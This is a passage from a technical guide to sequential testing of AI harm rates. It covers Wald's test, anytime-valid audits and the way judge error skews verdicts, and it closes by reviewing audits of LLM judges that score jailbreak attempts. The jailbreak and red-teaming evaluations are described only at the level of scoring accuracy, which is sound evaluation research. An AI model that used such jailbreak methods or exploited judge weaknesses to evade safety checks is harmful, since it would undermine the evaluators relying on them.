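The evaluator may set each bet after seeing earlier results, and so can also use those results to choose the next cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies this to audits that look for a system's weak spots. Such an audit tests whether any sufficiently common type of case has a success rate below a set threshold. It can't estimate an average harm rate, because the auditor chooses hard cases on purpose.

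Zhou and colleagues consider two null hypotheses. The *model's null* is that no weak spot exists, and rejecting it shows that the system has one. The *auditor's null* is that this auditor's strategy will eventually find one, and rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit. The auditor's null comes with a budget of m cases. An audit can fail a system early, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test has more than an α chance of correctly passing a sound system before the budget is used up.

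One experiment audited a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives from clinical notes, using 81 notes and 28 categories, such as housing and substance use. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. The threshold was 83%. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to sample the weak ones more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency.

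They report that such tests can reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. This is plausible if the auditor already knows where to look. For a category with 58% accuracy and a bet matched to that figure, the expected number of observations is about 17, ignoring overshoot. Auditors that used fixed sampling plans often missed the weak spots that Zhou and colleagues had built into simulated systems, and then passed those systems. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating such a pass as proof of robustness, which it would be only if the auditor were certain to find any weak spot eventually.

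For the refund agent, an adaptive audit is a good way to check whether any type of fraud succeeds more than 5% of the time, but it doesn't answer the running example's question about the average over all scripts.

The method also works for comparing two systems. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, test whether one robot control policy is better than another by multiplying the wealth by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀) after each pair of trials, where r₁ and r₀ are the two scores and ξ is the size of the bet. Scores can be any number from 0 to 1, so a robot that completes most of a task gets partial credit. On existing data from five hardware and five simulated tasks, the policies needed these numbers of trials:

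| | Trials available | Success or failure only, best method | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

Partial credit reduced the number of trials by 43% on hardware and 70% in simulation. These figures count the full number of trials for tasks that ended without a decision. In a vegetable-dumping simulation, the best success-or-failure method needed 154 trials of each policy, while partial credit needed 38. The same approach needed 1,420 of about 2,560 trials to rank four policies from a crowd-sourced benchmark, and it ruled out the worst policy after fewer than 20.

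A general method can need more trials than a specialised one. On artificial success-or-failure data, a test designed for that case needed 95 trials per policy on average, the method of Snyder and colleagues needed 118, and an older general method needed 225. Partial credit also changes what the test measures, since a policy can make more progress on average without finishing the task more often. An evaluator could score the refund agent by the share of the money it pays out, but the test would then measure average losses instead of the share of harmful trials.

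### Stopping when the estimate is precise

AISI's tool *optstop*, which Pilditch describes, has a different purpose. After each batch, it calculates a 97% *credible interval*, a range that contains the true rate with 97% probability given the data and prior assumptions. Sampling stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, which was 5 percentage points in the tests (the precision rule), or when the width has almost stopped shrinking, even if it is still above the target (the stabilisation rule).

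The tool can stop repeating one task while continuing with others, and it can also stop a whole group of tasks. The evaluator should put the tasks in random order, or an early run of easy ones may make the estimate look settled.

Pilditch let all nine test evaluations run to the end and recorded where the tool would have stopped. The savings ranged from 57% to 97%, depending mainly on the type of score. They were 59% to 84% for yes-or-no scores, the type in the running example, and 93% to 97% for scores on a continuous scale, because each continuous score carries more information. Stopping early would have changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. AISI suggests that new users begin the same way, running their evaluations in full while the tool reports what it would have saved.

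A short campaign may contain no rare events, so optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target when the estimated success rate is below 1%. For the refund agent, "success" means a successful fraud. None of the nine evaluations triggered this guard, as the lowest rate among them was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a rate of 0.65%. Without the guard, the tool stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With the guard, it stopped after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8%.

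However, that experiment switched the guard on for estimates below 10%, while the tool's default threshold is 1%. With the default, an estimate of 2.7% would apparently have left the guard off, and the run would have stopped at 120 trials. An evaluator who expects harm rates near 1% should raise the threshold.

A precise estimate doesn't control how often the verdict is wrong, because a narrow interval can still include both design rates. Wald's test can reach a decision while the interval is still wide. It fails an agent with two harmful results in eight trials, although the ordinary 95% interval runs from 3% to 65%. The precision rule also allocates trials poorly for a pass-or-fail decision. Measuring a harm rate to within 2 points takes about 95 trials if the rate is 1% and 456 if it is 5%, but Wald's test needs only 79 trials on average to fail a system with the 5% rate.

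Pilditch defends the method with the *stopping rule principle*, under which Bayesian conclusions depend on the data and the prior assumptions but not on why sampling stopped. The principle holds for what an evaluator should believe after seeing the data, but it does not limit the false-pass rate, which is how often a system with a harm rate of exactly 5% passes. Suppose an evaluator starts with a flat prior and passes a system as soon as the probability that its harm rate is at least 5% falls below 5%. With unlimited trials, a system with a harm rate of exactly 5% is certain to pass, because chance fluctuations will eventually push the probability that low.

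The intervals can also be too narrow. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. Precision-based stopping is a good choice for reporting scores across many tasks, where small errors matter little. An evaluator who needs a verdict should stop on the evidence for that verdict.

### Estimating the harm rate after stopping

A company that has passed or failed the refund agent will also want to know the agent's harm rate, and the obvious estimate is the share of trials that were harmful. With a fixed number of trials, this share equals the true harm rate on average, but early stopping distorts it. A cluster of harmful trials ends the campaign before later clean trials can bring the share back down. Under Wald's test, the observed rate for a system with a true harm rate of 5% averages about 8.6%.

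For a system with a true rate of 1%, the observed rate averages 0.86% across all campaigns, but 0.61% in those that end in a pass and about 9.4% in those that end in a fail. A developer who publishes observed rates only for systems that passed will therefore make them look safer than they are.

The evaluator can remove the average bias by listing every order of trials that could have produced the final counts and estimating p as the share that begin with a harmful trial. The first trial always takes place and is harmful with probability p, so its result alone is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of p. Averaging that result over all the possible orders keeps it unbiased and makes it much less noisy.

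Suppose the agent passes at trial 112 with one harmful result. That result must have come within the first 72 trials, because otherwise the agent would have passed at trial 72. There are 72 possible positions, one of which is the first trial, so the estimate is 1/72, or 1.39%. The same count for other endings gives:

| End of the campaign | Observed share | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at trial 72, none harmful | 0% | 0% |
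| Pass at trial 112, one harmful | 0.89% | 1.39% |
| Pass at trial 152, two harmful | 1.32% | 1.92% |
| Fail at trial 8, two harmful | 25% | 14.3% |
| Fail at trial 48, three harmful | 6.3% | 3.7% |

A single estimate can still be far from the truth, as the first row shows, so the evaluator should also report a range. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of trials is chosen in advance. They recommend a *confidence sequence*, a series of ranges with, say, a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. The final range is then valid no matter when the campaign stops.

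The evaluator builds such a range by betting against every possible harm rate separately and keeping the rates whose bets have not yet reached 20 units. To get an upper limit after a pass, the evaluator can bet against each rate above 1% in favour of 1%. After 73 clean trials, these bets have ruled out every rate above 4.98%, so the range is consistent with the pass. Spreading the bets over all possible alternatives gives a less specialised range, with an upper limit of about 7.5% after the same 73 trials. To report the narrower range, the evaluator has to choose the favoured rate before the campaign.

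Hsu and Shekhar also tried to narrow the range faster by choosing questions based on how earlier models had answered them. Choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than these more elaborate rules.

A confidence sequence computed from the scorer's labels still covers only the observed harm rate q. To cover the true rate p, it also needs some trusted labels, such as the human audits in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026).

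## What systematic scoring error does to the test

### From the true harm rate to the observed one

The calculations so far assume correct labels. Suppose instead that a language model labels the refund agent's conversations. It catches 90% of the wrongful payouts, so its *true positive rate* (TPR) is 0.90. It also labels 2% of the clean conversations harmful, perhaps because the agent promised to look into a refund that it never paid. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is therefore 0.02.

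In 1,000 trials of an agent with a 1% harm rate, about 10 conversations are harmful, and the judge catches 9 of them. It also labels about 20 of the 990 clean conversations harmful. That makes 29 harmful labels, of which more than two thirds are wrong. In general, the observed harm rate is

$$q = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p$$

Chakravartty (2023), in *Studies on Some Error Prone Attribute Sampling Inspection Plans*, credits this formula to a 1948 book by Friedman, Wallis and others from the Statistical Research Group.

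Wald's test uses only the labels, so its drift depends on q instead of p. In the running example, the drift is 1.651q − 0.0412, which is negative below an observed rate of 2.5% and positive above it. The formulas for the chance of passing and the expected number of trials also use q in place of p.

With that substitution, the formulas still describe the observed scores if the labels are independent and the scorer's error rates stay constant during the campaign. A judge that always misreads one fraud script the same way doesn't violate these conditions if each trial draws a new script at random, because every trial then has the same chance q of a harmful label. However, the formulas describe the system itself only if q is close to p.

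### A good system that looks bad

With this judge, an agent with a 1% harm rate has an observed rate of 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01 = 2.88%. That is above 2.5%, so the drift changes from −0.0247 to +0.0063. On average, each trial of this acceptable agent now adds evidence that it is unacceptable.

The agent would pass 97% of the time with correct labels, but with these labels it passes 37% of the time by Wald's formula and 40% by the exact trial-by-trial calculation. The small difference between the last two figures comes from overshoot. The false-fail rate is about 60% instead of the planned 5%.

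The fixed plan of 181 trials, which allows at most four harmful trials, also passes this agent only 40% of the time, so early stopping doesn't explain the low pass rate. A shorter plan of 59 trials, which allows none, passes an acceptable agent 55% of the time with correct labels but only 18% of the time with this judge. Chattinnawat (2013) found the same problem in factory inspection, where the usual way of designing zero-defect plans overestimates the chance of acceptance if inspectors make mistakes.

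An agent that never pays out wrongly still fails the test 26% of the time, because the judge labels 2% of its conversations harmful. The drift is zero at a true harm rate of 0.57%, so the test's effective threshold is now 0.57% instead of 2.5%.

A campaign's length is a weak sign of scoring error. With this judge, campaigns average 149 trials (122 by Wald's formula), compared with 113 for an acceptable agent with correct labels. About 34% of campaigns with this judge are still undecided after 152 trials, but so are 13% of those with correct labels. A long campaign could also mean that the labels are right and the agent's true harm rate is between the design rates. An agent with a true harm rate of 2.88% and a perfect scorer would produce labels with the same distribution as this judge's, so no analysis of the labels alone can tell the two cases apart.

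A lower false positive rate can also remove the drift. For an acceptable agent and a judge that catches 90% of harmful trials, the drift reaches zero when

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{0.025 - 0.90 \times 0.01}{0.99} \approx 1.6\%$$

A judge with that error rate labels more than 98% of clean conversations correctly, but the test still fails an acceptable agent about half the time.

### A bad system that looks good

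Now suppose the evaluator uses a rule that searches the payment log for refunds above a certain amount. It never labels a clean trial harmful, but it misses smaller payouts and catches only 60% of the harmful trials. An agent with a 5% harm rate then has an observed harm rate of 3%.

The drift falls from 0.0413 to 0.0083 per trial. It remains positive, so the evidence still points towards a fail, but because the drift is smaller, random variation has more time to move the sum to the lower boundary. The agent passes 33% of the time by Wald's formula and 36% by the exact calculation. Its campaigns average 145 trials instead of 79.

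The exact results for the three scorers are:

| Scorer | True harm rate | Observed harm rate | Chance of passing | Average trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1% | 1% | 97% | 113 |
| No errors | 5% | 5% | 5.0% | 79 |
| TPR 0.90, FPR 0.02 | 0% | 2% | 74% | 155 |
| TPR 0.90, FPR 0.02 | 1% | 2.88% | 40% | 149 |
| TPR 0.90, FPR 0.02 | 5% | 6.4% | 1.3% | 55 |
| TPR 0.60, FPR 0 | 1% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 93 |
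| TPR 0.60, FPR 0 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 145 |

Each faulty scorer makes the test more accurate for one kind of agent. The language model judge fails bad agents faster and more often than a perfect scorer would, and the log search passes more good agents. An evaluator who checks the whole procedure only on agents known to be bad would prefer the language model judge and not discover that it also fails most good agents.

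### Why stricter boundaries can make it worse

An evaluator who doubts the verdicts may want to move the boundaries further apart, which normally lowers both error rates. Whether this helps depends on the sign of the drift.

*Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2021) analyses tests that assume one pair of distributions when the data come from another. Scoring error creates this kind of mismatch because the test assumes harmful labels occur at a rate of 1% or 5%, when the actual rates are 2.88% and 6.4%, respectively.

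They measure the mismatch with *relative entropy*, written D(q‖p). It is the average evidence per trial for a rate of q over a rate of p when the labels really arrive at rate q. For an acceptable system, their result on the length of the campaign becomes

$$E[N] \approx \frac{b}{D(q\,\|\,p_1) - D(q\,\|\,p_0)}$$

where b is the distance from zero to the passing boundary. The denominator is the drift with its sign reversed, so this is Wald's equation for campaigns that all end at the passing boundary.

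For a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 1%, an acceptable agent has an observed rate of 1.89%. The denominator falls from 0.0247 to 0.0100, so a campaign with very distant boundaries takes about 2.5 times as long as planned. The approximation is poor for the running example's boundaries. It ignores the many campaigns that end early at the wrong boundary, so it gives 293 trials, while Wald's full formula gives 133.

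The formula applies only while the denominator is positive. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas prove that if the drift has changed sign, the error rate tends to one as the boundaries move outwards. Random variation can carry the sum to the correct boundary when the boundaries are close, but over longer distances the drift dominates and leads to the wrong verdict.

Wald's formula shows both cases. The table gives the percentage of acceptable agents that fail when the judge catches 90% of harmful trials and the evaluator plans for both error rates to be 5%, 1% or 0.1%:

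| FPR | Observed harm rate | Planned 5% | Planned 1% | Planned 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 4% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 12% | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 27% | 18% | 9% |
| 2% | 2.9% | 63% | 70% | 78% |
| 3% | 3.9% | 85% | 94% | 98% |

Stricter boundaries still help at an FPR of 1%, though much less than the evaluator expects, but at 2% they do harm. Lowering the planned error rate from 5% to 0.1% then raises the share of acceptable agents that fail from 63% to 78%. It also increases the average campaign from 122 trials to about 609, or from $24,400 to $121,800 at $200 a trial.

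Stricter boundaries can also raise the false-pass rate. If the log search catches 60% of harmful trials, they lower the rate from 33% to 16%. But if it catches only 40%, an agent with a 5% harm rate has an observed rate of 2%, and the test drifts towards a pass on average. Stricter boundaries then raise the false-pass rate from 69% to 86%.

#### How fast the error rates change

Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas also give a formula for how fast the error rates fall as the boundaries move outwards, but it can't be right in general. Their rate for false fails depends on how the data behave when the system is unacceptable, but a false fail can only happen when the system is acceptable. For the judge with an FPR of 1%, the formula implies that false fails become rare faster than planned, while the table shows that they become rare more slowly. The exponent h from Wald's method gives the correct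 rate. The false-fail rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/Aʰ, where A is the likelihood ratio at the failing boundary. With correct labels h is 1, and with this judge it is 0.33.

Their result on small mismatches is more reliable for tests with a fixed number of trials, where it doesn't use that formula. The error rate of such a test falls roughly as e^(−nE), and the exponent E measures how quickly extra trials reduce it. If the true distribution may differ from the assumed one by a divergence of up to r, the worst-case exponent is approximately

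$$E - \sqrt{r\,\theta}$$

where θ depends on the test. Because a square root rises infinitely steeply at zero, they conclude that the test is very sensitive to mismatch.

A small scoring error lowers the exponent only slightly. For two nearby harm rates, the divergence grows with the square of the difference between them, so its square root grows in proportion to the difference. The exponent therefore falls roughly in proportion to the shift in q, and halving the scoring error roughly halves the loss.

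The test is sensitive to small scoring errors because harms are rare, so a small absolute shift in q is a large relative one. One extra harmful label per 1,000 trials raises the observed rate from 1% to 1.1%, which by Wald's formula raises the false-fail rate from 5% to 6.5%.

### What factory inspectors learned

Quality engineers studied these problems long before language models were used as judges. Chakravartty traces work on imperfect inspection to Joseph Juran in 1935, and cites a finding that error rates of 25% or more are not unusual even among the most experienced inspectors. Hoag, Foote and Mount-Campbell added inspector error to the models for single and sequential sampling in 1975. Chakravartty reports that Kulapatrapa and Case studied its effect on sequential plans in 1976 and worked out formulas to compensate for it.

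Two 1992 papers examined Wald's test. Bagchi (1992) reported in *Impact of inspection errors on consumer and producer risks in sequential sampling* that inspection errors raise both the false-fail and false-pass rates, and that rejecting good items is "considerably more serious" than accepting defective ones. *Sequential tests to monitor lot attribute quality* (1992) also found that the test is more sensitive to one of these errors than the other, and offered a graphical aid for designing sequential plans when inspectors make mistakes.

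Other sampling plans show the same imbalance. Kotz, Johnson and Rodriguez (1983), in *Inspection Errors in Link Sampling*, studied a plan that settles doubtful cases by adding the results from the lots produced just before and after. For samples of 20 from lots of 100, they calculated these chances of acceptance:

| Inspector | Lots with 5% defective | Lots with 10% defective |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 96% | 54% |
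| Misses a quarter of defective items | 99% | 78% |
| Rejects a tenth of good items | 23% | 8% |

At 5% defective, the chance of acceptance was already 96%, so misses could hardly have raised it. But false rejections also have a larger effect than misses at 10% defective, where the chance of acceptance had room to rise or fall, even though the inspector makes false rejections at a lower rate.

#### Why false rejections usually do more damage

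A false harmful label adds 1.609 to the sum in Wald's test instead of subtracting 0.041, which leaves the sum 1.65 too high. A missed harmful trial leaves it too low by the same amount. But there are many more chances for a false harmful label, because there are 99 clean trials for every harmful one at a harm rate of 1%, and still 19 at 5%.

We can compare the two errors by asking how large each must be, on its own, to remove the drift. If s is the observed rate at which the drift is zero, a scorer that misses nothing reverses the drift of an acceptable system once

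$$\text{FPR} > \frac{s-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A scorer that makes no false alarms reverses the drift of an unacceptable system once it misses more than 1 − s/p₁ of the harmful trials. For some of the design rates used earlier, the limits are:

| Acceptable / unacceptable rate | Drift is zero at | Largest tolerable FPR | Largest tolerable share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.15% | 50% |
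| 1% / 5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 50% |
| 20% / 60% | 39% | 23% | 36% |
| 85% / 90% | 88% | 18% | 2.6% |

These limits mark only the point where the evidence starts to favour the wrong verdict, and the test's error rates are well above 5% before then. In the running example, the scorer can miss up to half of the harmful trials before the drift reverses, but can mislabel only 1.5% of the clean ones. If both design rates are a tenth as large, the limit for misses stays the same, but the limit for false positives falls to a tenth. An evaluator who tests for a rarer harm therefore needs a scorer with a lower false-positive rate as well as more trials.

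#### When misses are worse

The last row of the table shows the opposite of the usual pattern. If a skilful simulated fraudster succeeds in 85% of conversations with acceptable agents and 90% with unacceptable ones, most trials are harmful, so the scorer has few chances to raise a false alarm. Missing 3% of the harmful trials is then enough to reverse the drift.

When harms are rare, misses can also affect the test more than false alarms do, if the scorer's miss rate is much higher than its false-alarm rate. Chakravartty considers a plan that accepts a lot if at most one of 50 items is defective. At a true defect rate of 5%, a perfect inspector accepts 28% of lots. An inspector who misses a quarter of the defective items accepts 44%, while one who rejects 0.5% of the good items accepts 23%. The misses change the acceptance rate three times as much as the false alarms, but the miss rate is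 50 times as high. A log search with strict criteria may also produce many misses and almost no false alarms.

The consequences of each kind of wrong verdict matter too. Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, looked at factories that inspect every item in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones. False rejections increased the inspection work but reduced the share of defective items that reached customers, while misses did the opposite. For the refund agent, a false alarm may delay the release, while a miss may let dishonest users take money for months. An evaluator may therefore reasonably worry more about misses, even though they affect the test less.

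#### Do both error rates rise?

Results in the inspection papers seem to conflict on how inspection errors affect the risks of rejecting good lots and accepting bad ones. Bagchi reports that both risks rise. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, also report that errors flatten the curve of acceptance probabilities, so that bad lots pass more often and good lots fail more often. Chakravartty instead finds that the risk of rejecting good lots rises while the risk of accepting bad ones falls.

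The observed-rate formula explains the difference. The observed and true rates are equal when false alarms and misses are equally numerous, which happens at

$$p^{*} = \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})}$$

The system looks worse than it is below p\* and better than it is above p\*. Both error rates rise only if p\* lies between the two design rates. Chakravartty's main example has an FPR of 0.5% and a miss rate of 2%, so p\* is 20%. That is higher than any defect rate of practical interest in the example, so every lot looks worse than it is. The language model judge from earlier is similar, with p\* at 17%.

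If a scorer has an FPR of 0.5% and misses a quarter of the harmful trials, p\* is about 2%, which is between the running example's design rates. The observed rate is then about 1.2% for an acceptable agent and about 4.2% for an unacceptable one. The exact false-fail rate doubles from 2.9% to 5.9%, and the false-pass rate rises from 5.0% to 10.8%. The test no longer meets either of its error limits, even though neither drift has reversed.

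### Random mistakes and balanced mistakes

When harms are rare, random scoring mistakes usually don't cancel out over many trials. Suppose a human rater mislabels 2% of all conversations at random, regardless of content. At a true harm rate of 1%, the rater misses 2% of the few harmful conversations and flags 2% of the many clean ones, which gives an observed rate of 2.96%. These random mistakes systematically raise q, by slightly more than the language model judge's errors do.

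Mistakes cancel only if false alarms and misses are equally numerous. At a harm rate of 1%, a judge that catches 90% of harmful trials would need an FPR of about 0.1% for them to cancel. In 10,000 trials, it would miss about 10 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10 clean ones, so the observed rate would be 1%. The test would behave exactly as it does with perfect labels and need no extra trials, because a sequence of labels with a 1% chance of "harmful" is statistically the same whether or not each label is correct. About one in ten of the "harmful" labels would still be wrong, which matters to anyone studying those conversations.

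This balance holds at only one harm rate. If the same judge scores an agent with a 5% harm rate, the misses outnumber the false alarms and the observed rate is 4.6%. By Wald's formula, the false-pass rate is then about 7% instead of 5%. Errors that vary over time can distort the test even if they balance on average. A rater who is too strict in the morning and too lenient in the afternoon produces labels that depend on one another, and a sequential test may stop before the afternoon's errors offset the morning's.

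Several scorers can remove some of the error if they make their mistakes independently. Maisano and colleagues compare two ways of combining inspectors, and find that majority voting keeps the test reliable even at moderate to high error rates, while requiring every inspector to approve an item makes it far too severe. With three independent judges, each with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02, the effect on an acceptable refund agent is large:

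| How the labels combine | TPR | FPR | Observed harm rate at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.90 | 2% | 2.9% |
| Clean only if all three agree | 0.999 | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| Majority of three | 0.97 | 0.12% | 1.1% |

The majority vote nearly restores the planned test, but only because the judges' errors on clean conversations are independent. If the judges are three copies of the same language model and all score the same polite promises as payouts, the observed rate stays at 2.9%.

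## Measuring the scorer's error before and during a campaign

### Clean trials and the false positive rate

To measure a scorer, the evaluator runs it on a *calibration set*, a collection of trials with trusted human labels. The evaluator estimates the FPR from the clean trials and the TPR from the harmful ones, so the accuracy of each estimate depends on how many trials of that kind the set contains.

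Suppose the scorer raises no false alarms on 100 clean conversations. Its FPR could still be well above zero, because a scorer with an FPR of 2% has a 13% chance of such a perfect record. The 95% upper bound is the FPR at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/100} = 2.95\%$$

If a judge raises no false alarms on n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate (FPR) is roughly 3/n. In the running example, the judge catches 90% of harmful trials, and the test drifts toward the wrong decision for an acceptable agent once the judge's FPR exceeds 1.6%. 100 clean labels can't rule this out, because even with no false alarms the bound is about 3%.

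It takes 186 clean trials without a false alarm to show that the FPR is below 1.6%. Even then, the test could fail nearly half of all acceptable agents. To keep the false-fail rate within the planned 5%, the same judge needs an FPR below about 0.3%, and showing that takes about 1,000 clean trials. Each false alarm raises the number:

| False alarms found | Clean trials needed to show FPR < 1.6% | Clean trials needed to show FPR < 0.3% |
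|---|---|---|
| 0 | 186 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 295 | about 1,580 |
| 2 | 392 | about 2,100 |

Validating a good scorer will often take more clean trials than the first row suggests, because a scorer with a true FPR of 0.1% has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 1,000 clean trials.

A thousand labels is about nine times the 113 trials that Wald's test averages for an acceptable agent, so for a single campaign, having people label every trial takes less work. A calibration set is worthwhile if the scorer will be used in many campaigns and the conversations already exist, because 1,000 new ones at $200 each would cost $200,000. The numbers in the table are valid only if the trials are independent. If the conversations reuse a few fraud scripts, the evaluator has to divide the number of labels by the design effect here too.

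### Harmful trials and the true positive rate

In a random calibration sample, the harm rate determines how many labels of each kind the evaluator gets, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out. At a harm rate of 1%, 200 random conversations contain two harmful ones on average, and 13% of such samples contain none. If the scorer catches 90% of the harmful trials in the set, the 95% interval for its TPR is:

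| Harmful trials in the set | Caught | 95% interval for TPR | Random conversations to label at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55–99.7% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 78–97% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 82–95% | 10,000 |
| 200 | 180 | 85–94% | 20,000 |

With ten harmful trials, the TPR could be as low as 55%, and the test would pass more than 40% of agents with a 5% harm rate if the scorer raised no false alarms. With 100 harmful trials, the TPR could be as low as 82%, and the test would pass about 12% of those agents. Most evaluators can't label 10,000 conversations to find 100 harmful ones, so they have to add harmful examples deliberately.

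Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels. Errors in the two estimated rates make the predicted observed harm rate uncertain, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{(1-p)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}$$

where m₀ is the number of clean trials in the calibration set and m₁ the number of harmful ones. When the scorer is accurate, the best division is approximately

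$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}}$$

For the judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02, an acceptable agent has an observed rate of 2.88%, and the rule recommends 15 clean trials for each harmful one. However, the rule uses the observed rate q in place of the true harm rate p, and here q is almost three times p. Minimising the standard error directly gives 46 clean trials for each harmful one when p is 1%, and 9 when p is 5%. Random samples at those rates would contain 99 and 19, so the evaluator should oversample harmful trials, but most of the set should still be clean.

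A set of 900 clean and 100 harmful trials is a reasonable compromise. For an acceptable agent, it predicts the observed rate to within about 0.9 percentage points, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate.

The evaluator shouldn't select the extra harmful trials from those the scorer flagged. Suppose the same judge scores 10,000 conversations with an acceptable agent, and people label 200 of the 288 it flags and 200 of the rest. On average, this sample contains 62.5 harmful trials that the judge caught and only 0.2 that it missed, so the TPR appears to be 99.7% instead of 90%. The sample also overrepresents false alarms, so the FPR appears to be 41% instead of 2%. Weighting each group by its share of all conversations removes the distortion, but the estimated TPR then depends on whether the sample includes a missed trial. A better source is conversations known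 to be harmful from other evidence, such as a discrepancy in the company's accounts.

### How many flagged trials are really harmful

A scorer's *precision* is the share of the trials it flags that are really harmful:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\,(1-p)}$$

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a red-teaming tool that reported many successful attacks on a language model. When they read the responses, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase the scorer was matching. They estimate that the pattern-matching scorers supplied with most such tools have a TPR of about 0.9 and an FPR of about 0.3, but they report no measurements to support these figures. At those rates, about 14% of the flagged successes would be real if the harm rate were 5%, and about 3% if it were 1%.

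| Scorer | TPR | FPR | Precision at p = 1% | Precision at p = 5% | Precision at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 0.90 | 30% | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| Pattern matching, then a second judge | 0.77 | 3% | 20% | 57% | 86% |
| Language model judge from the running example | 0.90 | 2% | 31% | 70% | 92% |

The second row shows the remedy that Noumi and colleagues propose, in which a second judge with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10 checks only the flagged responses. If the two scorers err independently, their rates multiply. The combined FPR of 3% is still about twice the running example's limit, and the second judge also discards some real successes.

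They also found that tools often record an attack as failed when the scorer couldn't evaluate the response, for instance because a provider's filter had cut it off. They expect this to happen more often with successful attacks. If it affects a fifth of successful attacks, a TPR of 0.90 falls to 0.72. If the calibration set leaves out such responses, the TPR measured on it won't reflect this loss.

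Precision depends on the harm rate, so precision measured on mostly harmful responses won't hold when harm is rare. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked a judge on 270 responses and reports a precision of 94.4%, a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%. The last two figures correspond to 10 false alarms and 26 misses, each divided by all 270 responses. The precision implies that about 194 responses were harmful and 76 were clean, so the judge's actual false positive and false negative rates were both about 13%. At a harm rate of 1%, a judge with those error rates would have a precision of about 6%.

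### What audits of AI judges have found

The research organisation FAR.AI tests how easily *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, make leading models help with weapons or cyberattacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared FAR.AI's automated scorer with human labels on 600 attempts. The scorer counts an attempt as successful only if the response passes three checks, for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Its false positive rate was 2.3%, and it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks.

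With the reported 89.0% agreement, these rates imply about 8 false positives among 354 clean responses. The 95% interval for the FPR is then about 1.1% to 4.4%, so even 600 labels are too few to tell whether such a scorer would reverse the conclusion of the running example.

The true rates may also differ from the reported ones. Two-thirds of the sample was split evenly between attempts the scorer had flagged and attempts it hadn't. If the scorer flagged fewer than half of all attempts on those models, the reported FPR and TPR are both too high. The team also re-examined every disagreement between the scorer and the human labels, but not the agreements. This could only raise the scorer's apparent accuracy, because mistakes the scorer and the human shared went unnoticed.

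The misses matter because FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal only if the scorer records success on at least 75% of a domain's requests. If the scorer misses 23.6% of successes for every jailbreak, a jailbreak must actually succeed on about 98% of requests to reach 75% on average. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that the ranking of models holds because the error rates are similar across models.

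Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, carried out a larger audit. They attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to searching automatically for a prompt that works. One judge scored every response, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged. Only 1,437 of these, or 22%, were really harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round.)

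They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each model and attack, so that guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy depended on all three parts of the test:

- **The attacked model.** On responses to direct requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.
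- **The attack.** For Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that another judge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was 64% for one automated attack. It was 48% for a version that used a judge's scores to improve its prompts. Moving the judge's threshold can't fix such a poor ranking.
- **The kind of harm.** Accuracy varied between categories of harm and between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised the average from 57% to 70%.

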